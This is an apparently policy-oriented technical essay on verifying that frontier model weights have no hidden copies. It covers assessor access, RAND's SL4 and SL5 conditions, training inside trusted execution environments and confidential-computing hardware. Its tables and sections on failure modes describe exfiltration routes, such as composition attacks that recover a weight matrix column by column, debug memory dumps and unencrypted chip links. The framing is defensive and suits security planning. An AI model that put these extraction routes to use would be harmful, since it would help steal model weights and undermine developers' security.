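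Access to private documents can change an assessor's conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A public statement about copies could likewise be accurate but leave out how uncertain the company is about its inventory.

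Documents and answers supplied by the company are not enough to test whether the inventory is complete. METR (2025) used existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees to review an Anthropic risk report. Such evidence can show how a company tracks its weights, but to find a copy the company has overlooked or concealed, the assessor must also be able to choose which logs to pull, which servers to scan and which rooms to enter. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Planting copies is one such test, because a second assessor can repeat it a year later and compare the results.

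Redactions could become a problem when an assessor publishes the findings, because a file's size reveals roughly how many parameters a model has, and a developer may treat that number as part of the model's architecture. Instead of file sizes, the assessor could publish the number of discrepancies, how many remain unexplained and what share of the planted copies the search found.

An assessor who holds a complete inventory also becomes a target, since a thief could use it to find every copy. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It would be safer for the assessor to read the inventory on the developer's premises and take away only a hash, which can be used later to check whether the list has changed.

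## Moving more of the life cycle into trusted execution environments

Searches and interviews can miss a copy that someone made from plaintext weights months earlier. A developer could prevent such copies by training the model where nobody can read the weights. Developers now usually train on ordinary machines and encrypt the weights afterward, if at all.

### Two routes to an encrypted model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two ways to protect weights before they reach the inference servers. In the first, which they call "best-effort", the developer hardens the machines that train the model, encrypts the finished weights and immediately destroys the plaintext. In the second, the developer trains and finishes the model inside a TEE and encrypts it there for deployment. They present both as options for models that need SL4 or SL5, where even the owner may have to give up direct access to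 the weights.

| | Hardened training, then destruction | Training in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Where plaintext weights exist | In the training cluster and its checkpoints, until destruction | Only inside the TEE |
| Who could copy them | Anyone with enough access to the training machines or storage | Whoever can change the approved code or break the hardware |
| What the assessor has to believe | Nobody made a copy earlier, and the destruction reached every file | The code, the hardware and the key rules worked from the first step |
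| Main evidence | Access logs, the inventory and destruction records | Attestations, code audits and key records |

A developer can take the first route today, because it needs no new hardware. But if training takes 90 days and fine-tuning and testing take another 60, plaintext weights exist for 150 days. An engineer who copied a checkpoint on day 100 still has it on day 151, and the destruction records look the same whether or not the engineer made a copy. The developer also needs a complete inventory to know what to destroy, so this route depends on the claim that the assessor is trying to test.

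### RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5

RAND (2024) recommends confidential computing at SL4 where it is available, and sets three conditions:

- The TEE resists physical attacks.
- A key generated in the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance. The code may output the model's responses, but not the weights or the key.

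These conditions describe inference. Read literally, the third would rule out training, because a training program has to save new weights. For training, the developer would have to let the program output checkpoints, but only if they are encrypted so that the key inside the TEE can decrypt them. The second condition also needs adapting, because a large run uses thousands of machines and replaces those that fail. "Inside the TEE" has to mean inside a group of attested machines, which would pass the key to a new machine only after checking its attestation.

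For SL5, RAND accepts either of two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network, where several people must approve any removal of data. The other is a new kind of hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses secrets without revealing them. Existing HSMs protect small secrets, such as the keys behind the internet's root certificates. The proposed HSM would hold the entire model and permit only inference and restricted fine-tuning. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and had not settled how the devices would synchronize weights during training. RAND also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, but the standard has only four levels, so an assessor could not test a device against this requirement.

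RAND expects training to take place in the isolated network, which need not be a TEE. So a developer could follow this part of SL5 even if people in the building can read the weights. The assessor would then depend on guards, inspections and records of drives to rule out a copy.

### If the weights are created inside

Training from scratch starts with random numbers, which are worthless to a thief. This makes a stronger argument possible than any attestation from an inference server can support:

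1. At the start, no plaintext copy of the trained model exists outside the TEE, because there is no trained model yet.
2. The TEE carries out only permitted operations, such as a training step, a test or the saving of a checkpoint.
3. Every permitted operation either keeps the weights inside or encrypts them with a key held only inside.
4. Nobody can read the TEE's memory or obtain the key in any other way.
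5. No operation therefore creates a plaintext copy outside, however many operations there are.

This is a proof by induction. If *P*ₙ is the number of plaintext copies outside the TEE after *n* operations, then:

*P*₀ = 0 and *P*ₙ₊₁ = *P*ₙ, so *P*ₙ = 0 for every *n*

The argument covers the earlier case that attestation could not rule out, in which an engineer copied the plaintext weights to a drive before the developer encrypted them. With this arrangement, the engineer could still put an encrypted checkpoint in the cabinet but could not decrypt it. Undeclared copies can still exist, but only in encrypted form, and someone could read them if the key leaks or the encryption fails years later.

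To use the argument, the assessor needs an unbroken record from the first training step. Each time the run starts or resumes, the machines should attest to their code and to the hashes of the encrypted checkpoint they loaded and each one they saved. If a session loads a checkpoint that no earlier session saved, its weights came from somewhere else. Meta's main Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions on up to 16,384 GPUs, so attesting every GPU after each one would produce about 7.6 million attestations. Software would have to check them. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification with a log that reveals tampering.

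Such a record would change the assessor's estimate, unlike the 10,000 attestations from inference servers. An assessor might start with a 20% probability that a hidden plaintext copy exists, or odds of 0.25. They might also judge that a developer with such a copy would have only a 30% chance of producing an intact record, while an honest developer would always produce one. An intact record would then lower the odds to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, a probability of about 7%. The 30% is a judgment about how well the argument's assumptions hold.

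### How each assumption can fail

| Assumption | How it fails | What the assessor can request |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has audited all the code | A library or a compromised build adds a way out | Source code, repeatable builds and every approved measurement |
| Permitted operations are safe in combination | Someone combines harmless operations into a leak | The permitted sequences and the limits on their outputs |
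| Nobody can attack the hardware physically | Someone opens a chip or taps a link between chips | Records of access to the machines, and inspection of seals |
| Debugging has no exemption | One memory dump releases the weights | Every debugging session and every release of a key |
| The model comes only from this run | The developer repeats the training elsewhere | Records of all large computations |

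A training program is harder to audit than the loader that starts a finished model because it is much larger. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software, and that securing or replacing them would take very significant effort. Auditing the source code isn't enough if an attacker controls the machine that compiles it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that build tools for a TEE program were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them.

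The developer normally decides which code to approve, but the key rules could require both the developer and the assessor to sign every program. Neither could then approve a program that leaks the weights without the other noticing, as long as the assessor reviews the code properly.

**Operations that leak in combination.** Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks and say that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent them. A simple case uses the calculation *y* = *Wx* from a single layer. One permitted operation multiplies the table *W* by an input, and another returns a result to the user. Both are necessary for inference. But someone who can call them separately can choose an input with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else:

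*W* × (0, …, 1, …, 0) = one column of *W*

For a table with 8,192 columns, 8,192 such requests return the whole table.

The draft suggests two defenses. The chip's firmware can enforce an approved sequence of steps, so that a result leaves only after passing through the entire model. *Ascend-CC*, a 2024 research design that the draft cites, checks the sequence without relying on the main processor. Alternatively, the developer can merge many steps into one program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it cannot leak data, either alone or in combination with other programs. This needs no help from the chip's manufacturer but makes the software harder to write. Fine-tuning adds another risk, because users might extract the weights through repeated requests if they can choose the loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. RAND would limit that choice in hardware.

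To counter physical attacks, the SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and their memory, as well as around the component that holds the keys. The chip could erase its data when it detects an intrusion.

If engineers use a debugging exemption to take a memory dump on day 80 of a 90-day run, the file is nearly as valuable as the finished model. From then on *P* is at least 1, and no later attestation can bring it back to zero. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a system that can decrypt weights in debug mode can probably also decrypt them outside the TEE, so even an unused exemption weakens the argument.

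The argument concerns one set of weights, but the developer also has the code, data and settings that produced them, and could repeat the training on ordinary machines. The second model would normally have different weights and similar abilities. It could even be identical if the developer used the same random starting numbers and software that always calculates in the same order. RAND notes that reproducing weights requires the same data, methods and computing power as the original. The developer has all three, unlike most thieves. A full second run would be expensive and would show up in records of chip use, so the assessor should compare those records with the declared runs.

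A developer could cheat more easily by starting the protected run from a checkpoint it trained elsewhere. Step 1 of the argument would then be false, even though every later attestation would be valid. The assessor should confirm that the first session generated its random starting weights inside the TEE.

Outsiders could also steal the training recipe and train their own version of the model. A TEE around the weights does not protect a recipe that researchers keep in ordinary documents. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends dividing the recipe so that few people or places hold all of it. Protecting it against highly capable states could require isolated facilities and intensive vetting of staff.

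### A working prototype from 2023

Training inside a protected accelerator is technically possible. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a set of experimental extensions that Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore built into Graphcore's GC200 processor, which went into production in 2020. On a development board, ITX slowed standard training tasks by less than 5%, and training with ITX was up to 17 times as fast as confidential training on ordinary processors with AMD's TEE. The extensions took up less than 1% of the chip.

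ITX comes close to what the created-inside argument requires. Before training, a compiler turns the entire job, including the training loop, every data transfer and checkpoint saving, into a fixed program. The host computer cannot change the program once the job starts, and the data and model leave the chip only in encrypted form. The job also uses the whole chip, so no other program can run beside it and spy on it. But ITX was designed for several organizations that train a model together and release keys to the chip from outside. For a custody claim, the developer would have to give up any outside key that opens the trained weights.

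The prototype was also far from frontier scale. Each chip has about 900 megabytes of internal memory, so holding the 14-terabyte training state of a trillion-parameter model would take roughly 15,600 chips. Vaswani and colleagues did not encrypt the links between chips, and the component that anchors each chip's security was elsewhere on the board. They acknowledge that this left the prototype open to physical attacks, and propose fixing both problems in later chips. If the 5% overhead held for a frontier run, 90 days of training would take four and a half days longer. Encrypting traffic among thousands of chips could slow training further.

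### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

| Hardware | Date | Protection | Gap for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore GC200 with ITX | Made in 2020, published in 2023 | Data and model readable only within the chip | Unencrypted links between chips |
| Nvidia Hopper | 2023 | Private GPU memory, paired with a TEE on the main processor | No protection against physical attacks |
| Nvidia Blackwell | White paper in 2025 | Private GPU memory, paired with a TEE on the main processor | Isolation and code checks depend on the main processor |
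| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Announced in January 2026 | Encryption across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Traffic between racks needs its own protection |

In training, the links between GPUs matter more than any single GPU's memory. In some layouts, every server fetches the whole model piece by piece at each step. VentureBeat lists 3.6 terabytes per second for the links of each Vera Rubin GPU. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model could pass an eavesdropper in about a second. VentureBeat describes Vera Rubin as the first rack-scale system to extend confidential computing across the processors, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between GPUs. The article dates from the announcement, so it doesn't show whether the attestation will hold up in production.

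A short fine-tuning run could stay within one such encrypted rack. With 288 gigabytes per GPU, the rack's 72 GPUs have 20.7 terabytes of memory, so the 14-terabyte training state would fit with some space to spare. Pre-training on 16,384 GPUs would need 228 racks, and the data would have to travel between them over the data center's network.

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves the customer to secure that network. The design, for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, keeps weights from the host's administrators during execution, but applications must set up their own encrypted connections and use suitable storage. The design also doesn't protect against flaws in the application. For a training run, the developer's own software therefore has to encrypt the traffic between racks and every checkpoint. An assessor who sees valid GPU attestations should still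 check that both are encrypted.

The SL5 draft identifies further gaps in Blackwell. The GPU relies on a TEE in the main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who breaks the processor's TEE, as researchers did in 2025, may be able to reach the GPU as well. The draft calls for accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory, whatever the host's software does. These accelerators would also identify one another before exchanging data and encrypt every link between chips. According to the draft, manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

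### Weight enclaves and secure inference data centers

The draft combines such chips with a guarded, isolated building. Only signed code may run in its weight enclaves, even for research, and nobody can write and run code interactively inside. A new experiment would reach the weights as follows:

1. A researcher writes the code outside the enclave and tries it on a less sensitive model.
2. Reviewers test and evaluate it with attacks by states in mind.
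3. The organization signs the approved version.
4. The accelerators in the enclave check the signature and run the code.
5. Results leave through a connection with a physical limit on bandwidth.

The rules are looser in the surrounding network, where code that has not passed the full human review may run in confined environments. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many research experiments this way, without direct access to the protected weights.

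The draft also allows only people with the highest of five internal clearances to enter the building unescorted, requires at least two authorized people to be present at all times, and forbids wireless devices. It models these rules on US government facilities for secret intelligence. But the company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building, and the draft lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. An assessor could ask to inspect the building before the developer brings in the first accelerator, when it is easiest to see every cable and door.

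RAND's secure inference data centers, which aim for SL5, cover a smaller part of the model's life because they only run finished models. Designers divide each system into strictly separated parts, include only the features it needs and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. Having fewer features also leaves an assessor less to audit. But the weights arrive from elsewhere, and the data center cannot protect any copy left behind there.

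| Design | Work covered | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's isolated network (2024) | Training and research | Depends mainly on buildings and procedures |
| RAND's modules for whole models (2024) | Inference and restricted fine-tuning | No known implementation at publication |
| Weight enclave (March 2026 draft) | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability | Current accelerators fall short |
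| Secure inference data center (August 2026) | Inference on finished models | Buildable now, according to RAND |

A developer could combine the last two by training in an enclave and sending the encrypted model on a drive to an inference site. The site would receive the decryption key only after proving its configuration. The assessor could then follow one chain of evidence from the random starting weights to the servers that answer requests.

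### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that research would slow down. Reviewing hundreds of code changes a day is impractical. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND replies that better interfaces can ease the conflict, because most work doesn't require direct access to the weights. Even at SL3, it would let only 50 people access the weights directly, on an isolated network, and only 20 people make copies. The objection is also weaker for pre-training than for interpretability research. A pre-training program may change a few dozen times in three months, so reviewers could check every version, while interpretability researchers may change their code several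 times an hour. According to the SL5 draft, it is unclear whether its checks on sequences of operations will be feasible for training, fine-tuning or interpretability.

Debugging is a harder case because some faults appear only with the real weights. At SL5, RAND puts security ahead of availability and would forbid connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical production fault. If such a rule kept 16,384 GPUs idle for a day, the developer would lose about 393,000 GPU-hours. The developer would then be under strong pressure to grant an exemption, so the assessor should ask in advance who can approve one and how the log would show it.

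Losing the key would be worse than a day's delay. RAND's SL5 measures forbid any means of recovering a key, so a failure that erased every copy would destroy the model. A developer could keep the key in several TEEs at different sites to reduce that risk, but this would give attackers more targets. Encrypting a whole run also takes more than one key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights can exceed the amount of data some encryption methods can safely protect with one key, and the illustrative run from earlier wrote 30 petabytes of checkpoints.

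Cost is a serious objection for smaller companies. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people, and SL5 adds armed guards and constant supervision. Shielded buildings and special hardware are further expenses. Supporters can argue that the expense is reasonable for a model that automates AI research, the draft's main use case, because most of its value would come from work inside the company. That argument is much less convincing for a model that earns its money from public users.

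Developers would also depend heavily on a few chip manufacturers. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers cannot influence a chip once its design is fixed, so they advise developers to approach manufacturers before then. According to VentureBeat, AMD's Helios rack gives buyers an alternative to Nvidia that uses more open standards. But an assessor who relies on attestations also depends on the manufacturer, because its keys authenticate every chip. A second supplier doesn't remove that dependence unless the developer can use one supplier's hardware to check the other's.

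A shortage of skills may be another bottleneck. VentureBeat reports a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organizations used confidential computing in production, 57% were testing it, and 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations. The survey covered organizations in general rather than AI developers, but a custody argument built on millions of attestations would need people who can validate them well.

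### Moving one stage at a time

A developer doesn't have to move everything at once. What it can claim depends on the earliest stage that it has protected.

| Stages inside TEEs | Plaintext that can remain outside | What the developer can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment only | Every checkpoint and research copy | The serving copies are protected |
| Deployment, fine-tuning and evaluation | Checkpoints from pre-training | The later improvements never existed in plaintext outside |
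| All stages, starting with random weights | None, if every assumption holds | No plaintext copy of the model has ever existed outside |

The option in the middle row is a realistic next step, since one encrypted rack may be enough for fine-tuning. It would protect helpful-only versions and other dangerous variants, and remove weights from many research machines. But it would leave pre-training checkpoints exposed. These contain the most expensive part of the model, and a capable thief could finish training from a late one.

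Developers cannot apply the argument to models they have already trained. Encrypting an old model today, or fine-tuning it inside a TEE, does not show what happened to its earlier checkpoints. If a developer moves pre-training into TEEs in 2028, the assessor can use the new evidence for models that begin training after the move, but must still search for copies of older ones.
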